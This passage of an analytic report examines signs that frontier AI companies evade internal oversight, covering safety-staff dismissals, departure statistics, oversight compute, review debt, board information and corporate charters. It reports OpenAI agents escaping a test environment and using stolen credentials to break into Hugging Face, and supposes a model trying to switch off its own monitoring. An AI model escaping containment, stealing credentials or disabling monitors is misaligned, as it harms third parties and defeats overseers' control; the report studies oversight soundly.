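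Robinson's position mattered more than Coxon's as a check, because outsiders rely on launch reports to learn what a model did in testing. Yet he described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, and he did not accuse anyone of overruling him or hiding results from the board. His description fits a company moving too fast with everyone's knowledge better than it fits a captured one.

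### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR for an independent audit, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

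In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

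The three gave their side in separate posts and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on 8 October. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She replied that it had given her the access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site.

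Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the published statements. A company with valuable secrets would dismiss people who mishandled them, whether or not its leaders were also trying to escape oversight. The event Wang describes fits both explanations, since she agrees she had access to the mailbox and disputes only whether she was at fault.

Korbak's dismissal bears most directly on capture because he linked an oversight team to an outside tester, and his removal affected both. If the company did object to how he talked to METR, it matters whether a written rule already forbade what he did and whether managers had applied that rule to anyone else. It would count against the company if the rule was written afterwards or applied only to safety staff, or if the company refused to let anyone independent of the executives, such as a committee of directors, see the evidence.

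The three also wrote in the letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much narrower access. Outsiders can check whether this happens, and their account would become more plausible if it did. OpenAI's account would become more plausible if METR kept its access and gained a new contact with the same freedom.

Even a justified dismissal can discourage dissent. According to the letter, current employees had become afraid to speak up. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next.

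Including Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister, OpenAI dismissed five people in two and a half years who had raised an objection or worked with an outside check. Each time, the company gave a different reason or denied that the objection played a part. Repeated cases are stronger evidence than a single one, but the public hears mainly about contested dismissals. Nobody can say whether OpenAI treated safety staff more harshly without knowing how many other staff it dismissed for similar breaches.

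### Ordinary reasons to leave

Stock-market listings affect when employees leave. Anthropic filed confidentially for one in June 2026, with a reported target value near $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing its own at more than $1 trillion. Employees who want to sell shares have a reason to stay until they can, and far less reason afterwards. Existing shareholders typically can't sell until some months after a listing, so a burst of resignations then would be weak evidence about governance. A departure just before a listing deserves a closer look if the person forfeits shares, because they are giving up money to leave.

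Safety leaders also commonly leave for rivals or start-ups. Sutskever founded a company, and Leike and Schulman went to a competitor. A new job makes a departure easier to explain, but a stated complaint may still be a reason for it, since people who are unhappy with their employer look for other work. Where someone goes is weak evidence of why they left. A safety researcher who moves to a similar job at a rival may simply have had a better offer, but that explanation is less likely for one who leaves the industry, as Coxon did.

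Legal agreements can also keep people quiet. Kokotajlo could speak freely because he gave up his shares, and others in his position may have signed an agreement and said nothing. A silent exit from a company that uses such agreements is therefore ambiguous.

Departures became harder to interpret in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, publicly asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work at these companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He accepted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. He was also recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

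Anyone who now resigns on safety grounds may be responding to Bengio's appeal rather than to something at their own company. Suppose a safety leader has a 15 percent chance of leaving in an ordinary year and a 40 percent chance if capture is under way. A departure then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favor of capture. If the appeal adds ten percentage points to both chances, the ratio falls to 2.0, so the same resignation is weaker evidence of capture even though nothing about the company has changed.

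The damage to the checks does not shrink in the same way and may grow, because an appeal to people who put safety first will draw away those most likely to object. The staff who remain may be easier to lead. Comparing companies can recover some of the lost information. Bengio addressed every leading developer, so if one loses many more safety leaders than the others over the same months, his appeal is probably not the whole explanation.

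### How many exits make a cluster

Several departures close together feel more significant than one, and news coverage adds to this impression by grouping them. Departures can also cluster by chance, and a simple calculation shows how often.

Suppose a company has ten safety leaders, each of whom independently has a 15 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that exactly *k* of them leave is C(10, *k*) × 0.15^*k* × 0.85^(10−*k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from ten. This gives 19.7 percent for no departures, 34.7 percent for one and 27.6 percent for two. Three or more therefore leave in the remaining 18 percent of years, even if nothing is wrong at the company.

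An observer who follows five such companies will see chance clusters more often. The probability that none of the five has one in a given year is 0.82 to the fifth power, or about 37 percent. In the other 63 percent of years, at least one company loses three or more safety leaders by chance alone, and that company will probably make the news.

The table repeats the calculation for other exit rates and for a stricter threshold.

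| Yearly exit rate | Three or more leave one company | Same, at one or more of five companies | Five or more leave one company | Same, at one or more of five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 18% | 63% | 1% | 5% |
| 25% | 47% | 96% | 8% | 33% |

The 15 percent rate is an assumption, because nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. It is twice the rate for independent directors, which seems reasonable for an industry with high turnover. The results depend heavily on this rate. If Bengio's appeal raised it to 25 percent, the probability of three exits in a year at any one company would be close to 50 percent.

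Real departures are not independent either. Colleagues leave to start companies together, and a respected manager's exit prompts others to reconsider, so clusters are more common than the table implies. Choosing the window afterwards also makes clusters more common, because someone who looks for the worst twelve months in a company's history will find a worse year than someone who checks each calendar year.

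Around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left within months in 2024, and chance is a poor explanation for this. At a 15 percent annual exit rate, a company would lose half of a group of ten in only about one year in a hundred, and half of a larger group even less often. Many of the exits must have had a common cause, but the exit rate alone is not enough to identify it. Candidates include the board dispute, the company's commercial direction, offers from Anthropic and the loss of popular leaders.

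An unusually large cluster of departures can still be useful evidence. If capture doubled the exit rate from 15 to 30 percent, the chance of three or more exits would rise from 18 to 62 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Evidence of that strength is a good reason to look for other signs, such as a change in what the board hears, but it doesn't justify an accusation.

### Recording an exit

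By recording the same five facts about every exit, an observer can compare companies and will be less tempted to remember only the dramatic exits. The observer should start each entry on the day the exit is announced, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

The record of a departure or dismissal should state what the person's role let them see, delay or stop, because titles mislead. Headlines about Sharma made him sound like the head of safety at Anthropic, and Coxon had no oversight role. The record should include the same information for directors, because losing one who chaired a safety committee matters more than losing one who rarely attended meetings.

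An exit is expected if the person announced it long before, was retiring, or left after a share sale or reorganisation. Any other exit is a surprise. The observer should set these rules in advance and count dismissals separately, because the company's leaders decide them.

A record of a departure or dismissal should give both the person's explanation and the company's, with the date of each. It helps to note whether the person gave anything up to speak, and whether their complaint is about the whole industry, the company's priorities or a particular check that stopped working. Only a complaint of the last kind points directly to capture.

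**Replacement.** The entry stays open until the company names a successor. It should then show how long the post was empty and who appointed the successor. Three months is a reasonable limit on how long to leave a senior post empty, because developers release models so often that a launch is likely during a longer gap.

When someone new takes over a safety post, observers should check whether they can still delay a release, speak to directors without an executive present and share results with outside testers, as their predecessor could. A company can fill a post within a week and still weaken it by removing these powers. For example, if OpenAI appointed a new technical contact for METR who had to clear every message with the legal department, the contact could tell METR only what the lawyers approved.

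## Compute, budgets and staff for oversight teams

A developer can fill every safety post on time and still leave its oversight team unable to do much. The team runs the company's models many times and studies the results before a release decision. For this it needs compute (time on the specialised chips that train and run AI), experienced staff, a manager who will support it in disputes, and some power to delay the release. Leaders can reduce any of these without changing the team's name.

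Compute is easier to cut quietly than budgets or staff, because outsiders rarely see how a company divides it. A team that gets half the chips it asked for will skip some tests or run them on a smaller model. Its report will contain fewer alarming results, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence that the model is safer. A team's workload can also grow while its staff doesn't. If ten people examine eight models a year instead of two, each model gets a quarter of the attention.

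When safety teams report to a manager who also answers for research progress, that manager can settle a conflict between the two before anyone more senior learns of it. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). It was the second time in under two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research lead. NASA guards against this problem by having a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software on which astronauts' lives depend, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's arrangement does not meet that standard, although it may give safety staff a manager with more influence over research.

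An oversight team's right to block a release is harder to take away quietly than its compute, budget or staff, because someone has to rewrite a rule or ignore it. Some teams only advise and have no such right. Rosenbacke and colleagues call an untested power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and would ask each company whether anyone has ever used or tested its power.

### The 20 percent pledge

When OpenAI announced Sutskever and Leike's Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

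The team never came close to getting the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*. It got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned this team down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Tech Brew, summarising a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

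The pledge was also too vague to test. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that received 1 to 2 percent in its first year was on schedule. The team lasted ten months, but nobody could have shown that OpenAI had broken its promise until the fourth year.

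A fixed yearly share would have been easier to check and might have had little downside. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. When the extra safety compute comes from customers, spending it early is better in the baseline case, which is the opposite of leaving most of it to the fourth year. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they weaken the argument that a company must keep its promises loose to stay flexible.

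In May 2024, just after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. The company planned to fold the work into its broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development much more than theorizing about future ones.

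Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, did not believe that the team had become unnecessary. He argued that if it had, its leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on capabilities at OpenAI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the leaders were protecting their jobs, but executives may still have sincerely disagreed with them about method, expecting more from testing than from theory. Salib argues that even then, closing such a team within a year would be irresponsible.

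Whether the episode is evidence of capture depends largely on when the shortage began. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after the board dispute of November 2023, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If executives refused compute to punish a director for his vote, they were attacking a check on their power, but if they had always preferred to spend scarce chips on products, this was commercial drift. The team studied how to control future systems and did not approve current ones, so closing it deprived OpenAI of expert critics more than it removed an obstacle to any release.

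The team's compute budget would have revealed the problem months before the team closed, but the public learned of the shortage only when Leike left. Headcount would not have revealed it, because the team still had about 25 people when it closed.

### Teams that close or merge

OpenAI kept reorganising its safety work. Obsolete, a newsletter, reports that in October 2024 the company broke up its AGI readiness team and moved the work to other departments. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, lost two leaders in under a year. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 without announcing it, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had moved to a healthcare team by April 2025. A spokesperson said several teams now shared the preparedness work, and a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw it. The company's updated rules described the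 committee's role but did not name its members, so outsiders could not tell how independent they were.

In February 2026, news broke that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) says OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to TechCrunch, and quotes a company description of the team's focus as making AI "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But the website Ftrain quotes a different TechCrunch summary, which says the team existed to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. If that summary is right, disbanding the team did not remove any oversight.

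That August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the two sides agree on the main facts: senior staff within existing teams had taken charge of areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI added that they all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, and described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

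There is a reasonable case for such a split, because people can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them, while specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model in August, after the reorganisation, which shows that someone could still act on a dangerous result. The risk is that the people who must now declare a model dangerous work alongside those who want to ship it.

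Other technology companies have also closed such teams. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI. Critics said these decisions showed misplaced priorities, which is a different complaint from capture. Mark Zuckerberg already controlled a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he didn't need to close a team to avoid being constrained by his board.

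The closure of a team is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. An observer should find out who now holds the team's powers, as when a single safety leader leaves. For example, if OpenAI's biological tests continue under a named person who can stop a release, the check has moved, but if their results go only to the manager of the product, it has weakened.

### Shares and totals

Suppose a developer increases its oversight teams' compute from 5 units to 10 in a year, while its total compute grows from 50 units to 400. The company can truthfully announce that it has doubled the teams' compute, although their share has fallen from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. For the table, suppose also that compute for research and development (R&D) grows from 25 units to 100 and that the number of models to test rises from two to eight.

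| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight compute | 5 units | 10 units | Doubles |
| Share of all compute | 10% | 2.5% | Falls by three-quarters |
| Share of R&D compute | 20% | 10% | Halves |
| Oversight compute per model tested | 2.5 units | 1.25 units | Halves |

OpenAI's Superalignment pledge covered only 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of total compute could shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had 50 units at that date, it owed the team 10. If it later had 400 units, it could keep its promise in full by giving the team 2.5 percent of them.

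The share of R&D compute is usually the best of these measures for detecting weakened oversight. The share of all compute may fall for a harmless reason, because serving a popular product can use enormous amounts of compute without creating much new work for testers. Absolute amounts still matter when a test needs a fixed amount of compute, because a team with less than that cannot run the test, however large its share. But absolute amounts tend to rise at any growing developer. Anthropic alone has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

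### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how much of their R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they allocate compute. It included a snapshot of the company's own numbers. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

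One week is a short sample. A large training run could lower the share, and heavy testing before a launch could raise it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage does not fully measure the effort. The figure will become more useful if the company publishes it again using the same definitions. People could then ask about a specific change, such as a fall from 6 to 3 percent over a year.

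In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the compute needed for whatever it covered (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent it promised in 2023. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's compute, the system would add only 5 percent to the total. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because it excludes all other safety work.

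A company also decides what counts as safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may both prevent accidents and sell more subscriptions, and a developer could relabel it as safety work to report a higher safety share. As a remedy, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log all its computing jobs in a database, with details such as the chip-hours, type of work, user and model. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be enough to confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent of compute, the shares in their two example disclosures. The same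 error may hide a fall in the safety share from 6 percent to 3.

A better pledge would also specify when it takes effect. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that developers devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. An outside group calculates the index, so a chief executive could not delay the commitment by redefining the index. The company would still have to specify in advance which compute total the quarter is based on, or its staff could end up in the same argument as the Superalignment team.

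### Headcount when AI does the checking

Staff numbers are becoming a poor guide to how much checking a company can do, because AI now does much of the work in both development and oversight. According to IT之家, Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. An oversight team of the same size therefore has far more activity to check than it did six months earlier, even if the company has hired nobody.

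AI does most of the first-line checking. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that its live monitors had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors review work after the fact and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which only the 50 or so most serious go to a person.

A small group can manage fifty cases a week. If the monitors are good, Anthropic could halve the number of people reading those cases and perhaps lose little oversight. It would lose far more if someone changed the settings so that the most worrying transcripts never reached the reviewers, but the headcount would stay the same.

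Who can change the monitors' settings matters more, as does whether anyone outside that group checks a random sample of the transcripts the monitors did not flag. People are also valuable because, unlike AI monitors, they can report an executive to the board or resign in public. If AI replaces the whole oversight team, the company may detect more misconduct but have nobody who both holds the evidence and is free to act on it.

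### Time to build and time to check

Measuring the resources that go into oversight cannot show whether the checks are finished in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish two durations for each new generation of models. The time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with and what remains unexplained.

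"Review debt" builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has properly assessed the important uncertainties in the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 30 days, and its only review team works on one model at a time and needs 60 days for each. By 240 days after the first model is ready, the company has built nine models and the team has reviewed four, leaving five unreviewed.

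The paper does not treat any ratio between the two durations as safe, since a sound review may take longer than training did and a quick one may be excellent. Each developer would instead publish a rule in advance for what its reviewers must finish before the next major step, and would have to wait until they had finished it. The durations would show the pressure building up.

Developers could manipulate both numbers. They could start the building clock late, narrow the review until it omits the hard questions, or declare it complete before the reviewers understand the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks and the raw logs. Until one exists, a company would keep its own clocks and logs, disclose that it does so, and publish its definitions.

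A reduction in testing time is especially hard to interpret. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to *Obsolete*, a spokesperson replied that the company's practices were still rigorous and suggested that such descriptions were not very fair. Testing can take less time because the tools have improved or because parts of it were skipped. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if they knew what the review was supposed to include.

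Long delays can also have innocent causes. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from the agents behind the Hugging Face incident, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat those two months as a delay worth measuring, and nothing in their account suggests that executives caused it. Competition will also reduce the time for reviews at every developer, so growing review debt is weak evidence that any one of them is captured. A breach of the company's own review rule is more specific evidence. If leaders start the next training run before the required review is complete, and the directors learn of it only afterwards, the leaders have bypassed both the oversight team and the board.

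## What the board is told and what the founding documents allow

A board can overrule its chief executive only on matters it knows about. Leaders who want to avoid the board's oversight can tell it less or rewrite the documents that give it its powers. Outsiders can almost never see that a board is getting less information, but anyone can read the filing when a company changes its charter.

### What directors have a right to know

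OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their directors have strong rights on paper. Under section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, any director can inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove the purpose is improper.

Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had spread listeria and killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had known of positive tests for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no rule about what managers must report to it and no record of discussing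 the tests. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

In practice, directors depend on management for information. Most of them work part-time, and they can ask for a document only if they know it exists. Section 141(e) of the same law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers report, so they take little legal risk by reading only what executives send them. A director who goes to court for records has probably already fallen out with the chief executive, so such a lawsuit is a late sign of trouble.

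A director's right of inspection covers only the company whose board they sit on. Trustees, and directors of a nonprofit parent, depend largely on whatever access a contract gives them.

### How a board comes to know less

The table lists four ways a board can start to receive less information. Each has an ordinary explanation, so a director who notices one should record the details before drawing conclusions.

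| Sign | What to record | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers arrive late | Days between delivery and the vote | Faster product releases |
| Summaries replace data | Who wrote the summary, and whether directors can open the full results | Directors asked for shorter papers |
| Safety reports go through the chief executive | Who may write to directors, and who edits the reports | A reorganisation changed the reporting lines |
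| An observer loses a seat or misses part of a meeting | The date, the topic and who decided | Lawyers wanted to keep legal advice confidential |

Late board papers are the easiest warning sign to measure. If directors used to receive a model's test results a week before voting on its release and now receive them the evening before, they can still vote no, but they have no time to consult an outside expert.

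A summary can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose a model passes 46 of 48 safety tests, and in the other two it tries to switch off its own monitoring. A one-page summary that gave only the 96 percent pass rate would omit the most important result.

Routing the board's reports through the chief executive bears most directly on capture, because it lets the person the board supervises edit the evidence. OpenAI's board said it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because he lacked candour with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received an official warning for sending that board a memo. A written rule that only executives may contact directors would restrict all other employees in the same way.

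Of the four signs, the most useful is a board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, losing their seat, because it happens on a particular date to a person who can object. The other three usually come to light only if a director keeps a log. The chair of a safety committee could also publish a yearly attestation that the committee received full test results directly from the staff who produced them, a stated number of days before each decision.

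### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit still controls the business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to contest the change, but they agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments made to California.

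OpenAI's main internal check on safety is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The memorandum requires a contract giving the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

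The committee used to be less separate from management. Altman was one of its original members in May 2024. He left that September, and OpenAI declined to explain why, according to Obsolete. The chair is now Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety. These rights cover only what the company's directors see, so if executives don't tell the directors about an incident, Kolter has no automatic right to hear of it, although his committee can ask questions.

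The undertakings also keep public officials informed. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own special voting rights. It must also give notice before any material change to the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the larger changes. Delaware also obtained advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A missed notice would be a clear indicator because it would have a specific date and an official would have reason to complain.

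When the restructuring went through, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence appeared in May 2026, when Kolter testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, accepts this as proof that OpenAI is honouring the committee's power over releases.

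The Hugging Face incident is harder to judge. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the company's agents, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents went on to break into Hugging Face. By September the company had not said publicly whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The incident suggests capture only if executives kept those failures from the committee.

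The committee may also lack the means to investigate. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. But the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff or resources, it may be because the nonprofit hasn't asked for them.

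One possible reason is that the two boards have almost the same members. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second such director by late October, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. An outsider can check whether OpenAI keeps this promise by comparing the two boards' lists of members.

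### Anthropic's Trust and who can change it

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a different kind of check, called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's structure is meant to keep its trustees free of any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. A special share lets the trustees elect most of the directors. They have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

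*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company must tell them in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which gives their directors a chance to object. An earlier charter allowed only five calendar days to respond before a sale of half the voting power, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

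Before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the Trust was responsible for four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May 2026. By early October, the board had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The Trust had therefore been without a working majority for about five months, even though its powers had not changed. The Trust could have filled the seat itself, so the vacancy is weak evidence against Anthropic's executives. Still, an observer should record how long a board seat stays empty, as they would for a safety post.

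A more basic weakness is that stockholders can change the Trust. Its lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, as a safeguard against the trustees' own actions, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats this provision as a reason for doubt, because stockholders would not need the trustees' consent. When loops read the charter of September 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the Trust. Any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

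The listing changed who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, describes a single new share for an entity organised by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the Trust does not choose. Other employees get a separate class of share with votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic's shares were trading by 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

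On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need their employees' agreement to remove the Trust's powers. This is a real check, but the founders also run the company that hires and dismisses those employees. If AI takes over more of the work, there may be fewer employees left to persuade. Any change to which employees can vote, or how many must agree, would therefore be a more serious warning sign than an ordinary policy update.

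Because the Trust controls board elections, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement that listed companies have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of two directors from outside the company, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

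Anthropic's legal duty to the public restrains its leaders less than these voting rules do. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors could check whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target.

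### Charters and policies that change

Companies amend their charters and safety policies for many good reasons, so an amendment is useful evidence only if someone reads what it changed. Amendments can also go undiscovered for a long time.

Musk's company xAI began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with a stated duty to the public as well as to its owners. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported it from state records. Anyone who had checked those records every three months could have known about a year earlier.

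Anthropic has amended its Responsible Scaling Policy more openly. The company wrote in the original September 2023 version, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, that its safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. One critic reported that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

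In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version, which no longer commits it to pause on its own but does commit it to regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Mowshowitz finds a similar position in the October filing, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but treats slowing down as something the whole industry has to do. Losing the promise to pause matters because such a promise is most valuable when stopping is expensive. But Anthropic published the change and gave its reasons, so this is better evidence of commercial drift than of capture.

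OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, changed with less explanation. OpenAI published the second version in April 2025, shortly after *Obsolete* asked the company for comment on its safety staffing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update, but he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering. The update also gave more detail about how the safety committee worked.

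A document can also become weaker because nobody amends it. OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached "critical" capability. According to Not For Private Gain, the April 2025 version was still in force 17 months later, when OpenAI had already designated its Astra model as critical for cyber operations. The company therefore had to devise safeguards for Astra without the standards it had promised to write. On 18 August it said that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime.

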